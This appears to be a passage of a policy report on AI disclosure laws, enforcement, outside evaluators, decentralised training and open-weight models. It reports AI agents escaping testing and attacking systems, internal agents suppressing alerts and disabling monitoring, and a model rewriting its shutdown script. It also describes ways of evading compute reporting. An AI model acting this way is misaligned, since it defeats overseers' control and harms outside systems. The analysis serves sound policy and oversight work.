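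The briefings may matter more than they appear to, because a company can hardly plead good faith if it repeats a published claim after its directors have heard that the claim is false.

These protections don't cover contractors, whom the Legislature removed from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That is a large gap, since contractors often build and run the environments in which developers test models. In 2026, a contractor's mistake caused Anthropic's models to break into other companies' systems during security tests, and the contractor's staff were well placed to notice the mistake. New York's law has no whistleblower rules. The proposed "RAISE Act 2.0", a follow-up to that law, would be an obvious place to add them and to include contractors.

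The public will learn very little directly from whistleblowers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records act. From January 2027, the attorney general must write an anonymised annual report on them for the governor and the Legislature, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A subpoena can compel a company to produce records it has not disclosed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

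The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments that it did not provide. He also alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, because it endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. No ruling on these allegations had been reported by early December.

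Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, the public knew of about a third of the cases, but one log entry could cover several escapes.

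The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI answered the investigation. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

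OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri does not address the figure of 80.

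If OpenAI did withhold records, the suit gives the state a second way to get them, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other. Bonta has since repeated his accusations in public. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his November 22 newsletter, which says OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", but this statement adds no evidence.

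### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53, even though only the attorney general can sue for penalties under that law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out the four failures that SB 53 penalises, and the known facts fit each of them badly:

- *Failing to publish or send a required document.* The state's main complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models, which is a different matter from whether it filed its papers.
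- *Making a forbidden statement.* The ban covers only catastrophic risk and the framework. A promise to keep test environments secure might concern neither.
- *Failing to report an incident.* California officials had already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.
- *Failing to comply with its own framework.* Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. The document that OpenAI published to satisfy SB 53 is a different one.

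The remedies differ too. SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and end the alleged nuisance. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of those penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, and each could be penalised up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion.

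The Unfair Competition Law also forbids "unlawful" practices, so the state could argue that it covers breaches of SB 53. But the attorney general's choice of grounds suggests that SB 53 was of little use in this case. SB 53 penalises broken promises and missing paperwork, and a company can test a model dangerously without being guilty of either. General consumer law applied more broadly because it has no threshold of catastrophic harm.

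Lawyers for other developers could see the suit as a reason to publish less. Boone reports that Bonta relied on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for a lack of transparency, and a company that discloses nothing can still receive a subpoena.

### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

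Illinois will require each large developer to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor who reads the unredacted documents can catch problems that can't be found by comparing public texts, such as a summary that omits a bad result.

How much an audit finds depends on how precisely the company wrote its promises. An auditor can count an evaluator's working days but cannot check a phrase such as "where appropriate". Audits could therefore give companies another reason to write vaguely, unless auditors are also allowed to criticise the framework itself.

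Sample size also matters. Suppose a framework contains 40 checkable promises and the company has broken four. An auditor who tests ten at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four. Testing 20 reduces that chance to about 5%. A published audit report should therefore specify how many promises the auditor tested and who chose them.

Federal commitments may produce audits sooner. On September 29, 2026, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until those standards exist, an auditor will mostly have to judge a company by the company's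 own rules.

The companies hire the auditors and can replace them, so the auditors will have the usual difficulty criticising their clients. The accord is also voluntary, and state law sets no penalty for missing either date. However, a company that falsely announced it had met the accord's standards could break California's ban on false statements if the claim concerned its management of catastrophic risk.

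### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor mainly checks records, while an evaluator working inside the company can test the models, including ones that no customer has used. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and, in *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

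| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each group |
| Company's power over reports | May require narrow redactions; no veto | May redact confidential information and request delays |

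OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of September 12. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

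The agreements are short and narrow in subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluations and use by OpenAI's staff, and whether monitoring the models' reasoning could detect it.

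A favourable evaluation can mean very little when the company being evaluated sets its scope. If the company carried out 20 training runs and picked five for an evaluator to examine, the other 15 would remain unexamined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo used that freedom within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Every agreement with an outside evaluator should include this right, because readers cannot interpret the findings without knowing what the evaluator was kept from seeing.

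METR had also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring, with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and published the gaps they found in October.

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on access and on publication. But neither company's evaluators are much like bank examiners, who work for the government and can't be dismissed by the banks they examine. The laws give the companies' evaluators no powers. SB 53 requires a company to summarise their involvement, but a single sentence could be enough. If that sentence implied that the evaluators had full access when the company had restricted it, it might be misleading enough to violate the ban.

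### What a violation costs

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

Suppose Larkfield, which takes in $700 million a year, launches a model three days early by cutting short the time it promised its evaluator. Three days' revenue is about $5.8 million, but most of those sales would probably have come later anyway, so suppose the real gain is $1.5 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win the $1 million maximum for one violation, Larkfield would still gain $500,000. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $200,000.

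A single early launch could involve several violations, such as breaking the framework, claiming to have followed it and publishing an inaccurate transparency report. California's maximum penalty for those three would be $3 million. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the same three could cost up to $7 million if a court treated them as successive. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't say how to count violations, and a drafter who copies it should add a rule for this.

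Earlier versions of both states' bills set higher maximum penalties. The California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the late amendments. New York's amendments reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster reports. With a $10 million penalty for one violation, Larkfield's early launch would lose money on average once the chance of being caught and fined the maximum passed 15%. The EU's AI Act lets fines rise with a company's revenue. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million.

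Besides leading to a fine, a public lawsuit can frighten customers and investors, which probably matters more to the largest developers than a $1 million fine. But the threat of a lawsuit deters only violations that someone is likely to discover, so a law with low fines depends heavily on good checks.

### Should verification have come first?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

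The events of 2026 support this fairly well. The public first learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, and of the agents on the German wiki from outside researchers. The figure of 80 losses of control came from the attorney general's investigation. None of this came from a document that SB 53 requires. But the Midas Project's accusation about missing assessments came from comparing such documents, which suggests they are more useful for catching omissions than for uncovering events.

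Defenders of SB 53 argue that disclosure has to come first because it produces the evidence for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his co-writers call the law "a critical first step" and accept that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Some of the people behind the report know the subject well but have since moved to organisations with a stake in the question. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

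There is a good argument for requiring companies to publish frameworks before requiring audits. Auditors need commitments to check, and if legislators had required audits first, they would have had to write those commitments themselves. A second criticism from Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports this order, perhaps unintentionally. The group notes that SB 53 would let a company write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and that company would pass an audit as long as its statement was accurate. Verification is therefore worth little until a law also sets a minimum standard, and published frameworks are the best available material for deciding what that standard should be.

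The argument justifies delaying audits, but not indefinitely. California has set no date for them, so its Legislature would have to pass another bill, which some of the companies that opposed the last one would probably fight. Illinois's first law requires audits starting in 2028. By then, large developers will have been publishing frameworks under California's law for two years, which should be long enough for auditors to know what to look for.

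## Applying the duties to models trained by many parties

The state laws put every duty on the developer, who must write the framework, publish the transparency report and report incidents. Some groups now train models on computers that belong to many independent owners, which can make it unclear who the developer is, or whether there is one.

The duties apply as usual when one company trains a model across several distant data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and separates it from decentralised training, since policy debates often confuse the two. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies usually do it to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites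 spread over thousands of kilometres. For such a run, the company adds up the compute from all its sites, its duties depend on its own revenue, and its framework has to cover the weights as they move between sites.

In decentralised training, independent parties contribute the computers. Kryś and her colleagues reserve the term for runs without a central coordinator, and found in July 2025 that no project had fully achieved this. A company still coordinates most projects, but some of these companies control much more than others.

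### How independent parties train one model

In ordinary training, the chips adjust the weights many thousands of times and exchange results after every adjustment, or step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, a full exchange is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit a second. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, with contributors on several continents. Each step took about 23 seconds of computing. If the machines had made a full exchange at that speed after every step, they would have spent only an eighth of their time computing.

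A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, avoids this by making exchanges rare. Each round has five stages:

1. All participants start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its update.
4. The participants compress their updates and share them.
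5. Everyone averages the updates and applies the average to the starting copy, so all the copies are identical again.

INTELLECT-1 ran 100 steps between exchanges, which took about 38 minutes. If each exchange had taken 160 seconds, the machines would have spent 93% of their time computing. The exchanges actually took about seven minutes, so the figure was 84%. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

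Compressing the updates that participants send makes it possible to train larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block of 4,096 needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The full update shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants kept whatever they had not sent and added it to later updates.

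DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more participants join. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute to reach the same performance. A compute threshold would therefore tend to overstate the abilities of a model trained this way.

DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold a complete copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that took at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, prices at about $50 an hour. His company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model so each participant holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Pluralis, another start-up, also splits its models and has trained one with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

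### The runs so far

The compute figures below are calculated with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. The sizes come from Lidin and colleagues, from Cruz, and from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 |
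| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 150,000 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 21,000 |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of any of these runs. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. Macrocosmos also appears to have rented all 48 chips itself, so under the law it would be an ordinary developer, even though the chips came from several providers and were unusually spread out.

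INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved contributors, but anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, which implies at least 160 chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. Import AI judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

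Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, because the projects must find enough computers. For comparison, it estimates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's. It also estimates that the equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and that the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. That is 30 times California's threshold. Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a manageable problem, but thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to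 reach the frontier this decade.

### Who is the "person" who trained the model?

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, defines a frontier developer as a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. That person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The act's definitions do not include "person", and at least five kinds of participant might qualify as frontier developers.

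The coordinator is the strongest candidate. Covenant AI chose the design and data for Covenant-72B, wrote the training software and set the schedule, so it initiated the training in any ordinary sense. Whether it "used" the computing power is less clear, since the chips belonged to others. But a company that rents chips from a cloud provider also uses computing power it doesn't own, and a coordinator that sets the work and rewards contributors with digital tokens is in much the same position.

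Anyone who publishes a planned number of parameters and tokens has also published how much compute they intend to use. This undermines an objection a coordinator might raise, that it cannot order anyone to take part. When fewer contributors than expected joined the Covenant run, the company had to lengthen the schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

The meaning of "used" matters even when one company supplies nearly all the computing power. A public dashboard for the 8-billion-parameter run showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. In a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations with the same split, the company's own machines would perform about 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If only its own machines counted, the company could avoid the law by having outside contributors supply the other 8%.

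The people who wrote the software are much weaker candidates for responsibility. Those who published DiLoCo did not start the runs that use it, and making them responsible for those runs would be like holding a spreadsheet program's makers responsible for every budget made with it. Someone who writes the software and also starts a run is responsible as its coordinator.

The contributors did train the model, in a literal sense, but each used only part of the compute. If 20 equal contributors train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, each has used 10^25. The model is clearly a frontier model, because that definition is based on total compute, but there may be no frontier developer unless the coordinator counts as having used all of it. California could argue that the group as a whole is the "person", and the act's instruction to construe it liberally would support that reading. A partial precedent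 is a 2023 ruling by a federal court in California that Ooki DAO, a trading project run by the votes of its token holders, was a "person" under commodities law. However, nobody had appeared to defend the project, and commodities law has its own definition of "person".

Holding a project's tokens is more like owning shares than training a model, unless the tokens bring control. Covenant-72B was trained over Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report on that run, explains that participants called validators deposit tokens, score the contributions and assign the rewards. The validator with the largest deposit, which also keeps the official copy of the model, therefore has some of the powers of a developer.

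Outsiders can struggle to tell who has control. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor, alleging that its co-founder Jacob Steeves had asserted his authority over Covenant's part of the network. The Block, which reported the accusation in *'It is decentralization theatre'*, had asked Steeves for comment. If Dare is right, a regulator that wrote only to Covenant AI would have missed the person with final authority.

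Publishers of model weights are easy to identify, but they may not meet SB 53's definition of a frontier developer. Putting weights on a public website counts as deploying the model, but the law requires a transparency report only from a frontier developer. A publisher that neither trained the model nor started its training is not one, so it does not have to publish a report.

The same part of Bittensor has since produced a model without an ordinary training run. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026. Participants downloaded the current best version, trained it further, and submitted the result, which became the new champion if it predicted text better by a set margin. The champion changed 203 times in 2,163 contests. Each participant chose its own data, hardware and training time, so it may be that no one knows the total compute. If the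 work inherited from earlier champions counted toward each new trainer's total, a participant who spent a few hundred dollars could become a frontier developer by taking the model past 10^26. Otherwise, the model could pass 10^26 without any participant becoming a frontier developer.

### Revenue, frameworks and incidents

If a court treats the coordinator as the developer, the combined revenue of the coordinator and its affiliates determines whether it must write a safety framework. Contributors are not affiliates unless they control the coordinator or share an owner with it, so a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue could supply a third of the computing power without moving the project into the higher tier. The market value of a project's tokens does not count either, because the test concerns revenue. The token of Covenant's main project reached a market value above $1.5 billion,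 according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). SB 53 leaves open whether tokens that a project issues to itself are revenue.

Most coordinators would therefore be frontier developers of the smaller kind, and nobody would owe a framework or an account of the risks.

Counting the revenue of everyone who supplies computers would close that gap, but it would also count donors. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing time donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token and was due to process 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times the compute of Covenant-72B. This run has an obvious organiser, and the foundation only paid for it. Attributing a donor's wealth to the project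 could discourage such gifts without telling the public anything more about the model.

A coordinator that had to write a framework could not promise much about security. In a training run like Covenant-72B, anyone with eight suitable chips can join, and every contributor holds a full copy of the current weights. SB 53 doesn't count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop it, so dozens of strangers could hold a frontier model before any transparency report was due. The coordinator can control which updates enter the official copy. It could promise to stop accepting updates at set points until it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, though contributors could continue training from the last copy without the coordinator.

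Incidents would be even harder to handle. Covenant's validator tested a sample of the updates by checking whether they improved the model's predictions, and penalised participants who seemed not to have trained on their assigned data. These checks catch lazy or copied work but are not designed to find harmful behaviour that a contributor deliberately trained into the model. SB 53's incident list includes unauthorised changes to the weights that cause death or injury, but it is hard to say which changes are unauthorised when anyone may submit one. The list also includes a model deceiving its frontier developer, but this may not cover a model deceiving a contributor. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, but contributors have no duty to tell the coordinator what happened on their machines.

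### Remedies and where they fail

*Naming a responsible coordinator.* A law could forbid anyone from starting a training run planned above the threshold until one legal person has registered as responsible for it. This would work for every run in the table, since each has an identifiable company behind it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a similar approach, usually treating the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of the consortium's model.

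The remedy fails when the coordinator leaves. BlockEden.xyz reports that after Covenant AI's departure, participants restarted its three projects from the public code without a central operator. (The company sells services to blockchain projects and has an interest in making them look resilient, but the later contest confirms that at least one of the three survived.) A coordinator may also be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay a fine. A legislature could require coordinators to post a deposit against fines. Bittensor responded to the departure by proposing that project owners lock up tokens for months or years, and a similar lock could serve as the deposit. However, strict rules for coordinators would give projects a reason to operate without one.

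The simplest change would be to pool the compute, by defining a frontier developer as someone who uses the required amount "alone or together with others". The EU's threshold already applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, so the number of parties supplying it doesn't matter there. Pooling determines whether a training run creates duties, but not who has them. If every contributor has them, then in a run on 1,700 people's home computers, each owner would need legal advice. If only contributors supplying at least 10% of the compute have them, nobody would have duties in a run with 20 equal contributors, and a large contributor could avoid them by splitting itself into smaller entities. Pooling therefore works only alongside a rule that identifies one responsible party.

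Reporting by cloud providers would help find unregistered training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that providers could use existing billing records now and check customers' identities soon. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

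These checks work best when a customer has one large account. If 20 contributors to a run of 10^26 operations each use a different provider, each provider sees only 5 × 10^24. A warning set at 10% of the threshold would never go off, while one set at 1% would catch all 20 but also every other customer that spent at least about $1.4 million renting chips at $2 an hour. An older rule, in President Biden's executive order, concerned clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second with very fast internal networks. A contributor with eight chips has 2,500 times less capacity, or 4 × 10^16 operations a second, even at 5 × 10^15 per chip.

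Kryś and colleagues warn that a single company could split a training run between compute providers to avoid detection, a practice they call compute structuring. Providers might detect it by comparing how much data their customers exchange and with which addresses, but they would have to share information with each other. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen that interval or disguise the pattern. These checks also wouldn't cover anyone who trains on their own chips.

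Chips could be built to count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. One design that Ansari reviews uses 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, in total about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. No working prototype exists. Development would take between 18 months and four years, and wide deployment another four, so a programme that began today would be ready in mid-2032 at the earliest. The count also would not show whose model the operations trained, so for a decentralised run, someone would still have to connect the counts from hundreds of owners.

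*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the largest data centres regularly report their usage, and that auditors send coded challenges to random chips to check whether they are being used for an undeclared training run. Belfield concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if distributed training advanced. Inspecting the largest sites is a sensible way to monitor the leading companies, but a decentralised run need not use those sites.

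The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider, which includes anyone who has a model developed and places it on the market under their own name. A state could copy this by requiring whoever first publishes or sells a frontier model to produce the transparency report if no developer has. The publisher could test the model for dangerous capabilities without knowing how it was trained.

A publisher would be unable to make some other disclosures. On its page for Teutonic-I, Dendrite Holdings states that no safety alignment is documented and doesn't identify the 12 datasets used in the contest. A publisher's duty also begins only after training ends, and someone can upload the weights anonymously. Pluralis' *A Third Path Protocol Learning* describes models that no participant could publish, because each participant holds only a piece of the model and the network runs it jointly. For such models,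 a duty on deployers would have to fall on whoever sells access to the network.

Making a registered coordinator responsible, with the deployer as the fallback, seems the best of these combinations. The coordinator can act during training, when its decisions still affect the model, and the deployer can usually still be found after the coordinator has gone. Cloud records could be used to check the coordinator's figures. This arrangement would still miss an anonymous group that trains on its own hardware and keeps the model to itself.

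### Are these runs too small to matter?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* expresses a common view, and the evidence for it is good. The largest decentralised run used 1/210 of the compute set as California's threshold, and the model it produced resembles one from 2023. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any improvement in the method and still have far more chips. They also see benefits, such as spreading power more widely and letting people contribute private data without handing it over. Legislating now could damage a useful experiment to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

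Decentralised projects could still pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations without catching up with the frontier, because the threshold is fixed while their training runs grow. If their training compute grew twentyfold a year from the level of Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass the EU's threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. At fivefold a year, they would pass California's in mid-2029.

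The evidence since March supports the later date. On the twentyfold trend, the largest run by December would have used about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, and no run in the table comes near that. BlockEden.xyz reported that Covenant's successors planned a trillion-parameter run for May, but the model they published in August, Teutonic-I, has 8.6 billion parameters. Its page reports an MMLU score of 75.3%, well above that of Covenant-72B, which is about eight times larger. The page doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the result, and it reports no check for leaked test questions. If the score is valid, these projects are becoming more capable faster than their compute would suggest.

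Legislators could change the definition of a developer at almost no cost while the law covers no multi-party training run, and before any project has a reason to lobby against the change. Duties on contributors and special hardware would cost much more and can wait until there is evidence that these runs are growing.

Post-training may bring the problem sooner than training from scratch. Separate machines can generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs with little communication. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach, with more than 800 contributing machines, to produce INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do slightly worse than QwQ-32B. But a group that began with an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would need only a little over 10^25 more to pass California's threshold. That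 is about 21 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, compared with 210 times for a model trained from scratch.

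## Applying the duties to open-weight models and their derivatives

The disclosure laws treat open-weight models almost the same as models that developers keep on their own servers and sell access to. This works fairly well for documents due before release, but badly for most duties that apply afterward. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, add filters quickly or shut it off. The developer loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model on their own machines.

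### Which duties survive the release

Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, so the developer must publish a transparency report, as it would for a product launch. A large developer must also follow its safety framework when it decides to release the weights. Its security practices for "unreleased model weights" no longer apply to that model once the weights are public.

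The duty to report critical safety incidents still applies to open-weight models, but it has little practical effect. Of the four kinds of incident, theft or unauthorised alteration of weights can hardly happen once a licence lets everyone copy and alter them. A model can deceive its developer only where the developer runs it, because the developer doesn't monitor other people's copies. The developer must still report a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone, but the 15 days start when it discovers the incident, and it has no logs of how others use their copies.

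A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes a case of this kind. Someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used downloaded weights, DeepSeek would have had no record of it. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so a victim or researcher could report one that the developer doesn't know about, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

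In Europe, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues for as long as people use the model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on research papers, complaints and news reports to meet that duty.

Nobody can fully withdraw a faulty open-weight model once others have copied it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order a developer to take a model off the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Such an order could remove the official download but not the copies, which other companies may have adapted, renamed and built into their products. Even a company willing to stop using a model may take a long time to replace it. DoorDash told the House investigators that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger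 system, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026).

Downloaded weights don't include the filters on a developer's servers, so tests of the hosted version may not show how the downloaded model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. A transparency report that gave only the second figure would be accurate for the hosted version but would understate the rate for the downloaded model by a factor of more than three. SB 53 doesn't specify which version a developer must test. A drafter should require results for the weights without added guardrails and for a copy that testers have fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

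### One model and four parties

This example involves four hypothetical parties. A has $3 billion in revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. B fine-tunes that model with another 10^23 operations and publishes the result. C uses B's model to generate a trillion tokens of text and trains a small model with 8 billion parameters on them. D runs the public website where people download all three models.

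| Party | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the duties of a large frontier developer | All the duties for a model with systemic risk |
| B | None on the narrower reading; those of a frontier developer on the wider one | No duties as a provider |
| C | None | None, or the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model, depending on which compute counts |
| D | None | No duties as a provider |

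Whether B is a frontier developer in California depends on whether a base model's compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total, the question raised earlier by Airbnb's use of Qwen. The statute counts modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the wider reading, the preceding model can be anyone's, so A's compute counts toward B's total, which comes to about 2.001 × 10^26 and makes B a frontier developer. On the narrower reading, the law counts only what a developer does to its own successive models, and B has used a thousandth of the threshold. The word "preceding" fits the wider reading well, since fine-tuning someone else's model is an obvious way to modify a preceding one.

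The consequences support the narrower reading. At the chip speed and price assumed in earlier examples, 10^19 operations cost about $14. On the wider reading, a student who spent that much fine-tuning A's model would be a frontier developer, and would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report before sharing a substantially modified version. The Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it is hard to believe that it meant to include the student. The same question about which reading applies will arise in New York from January.

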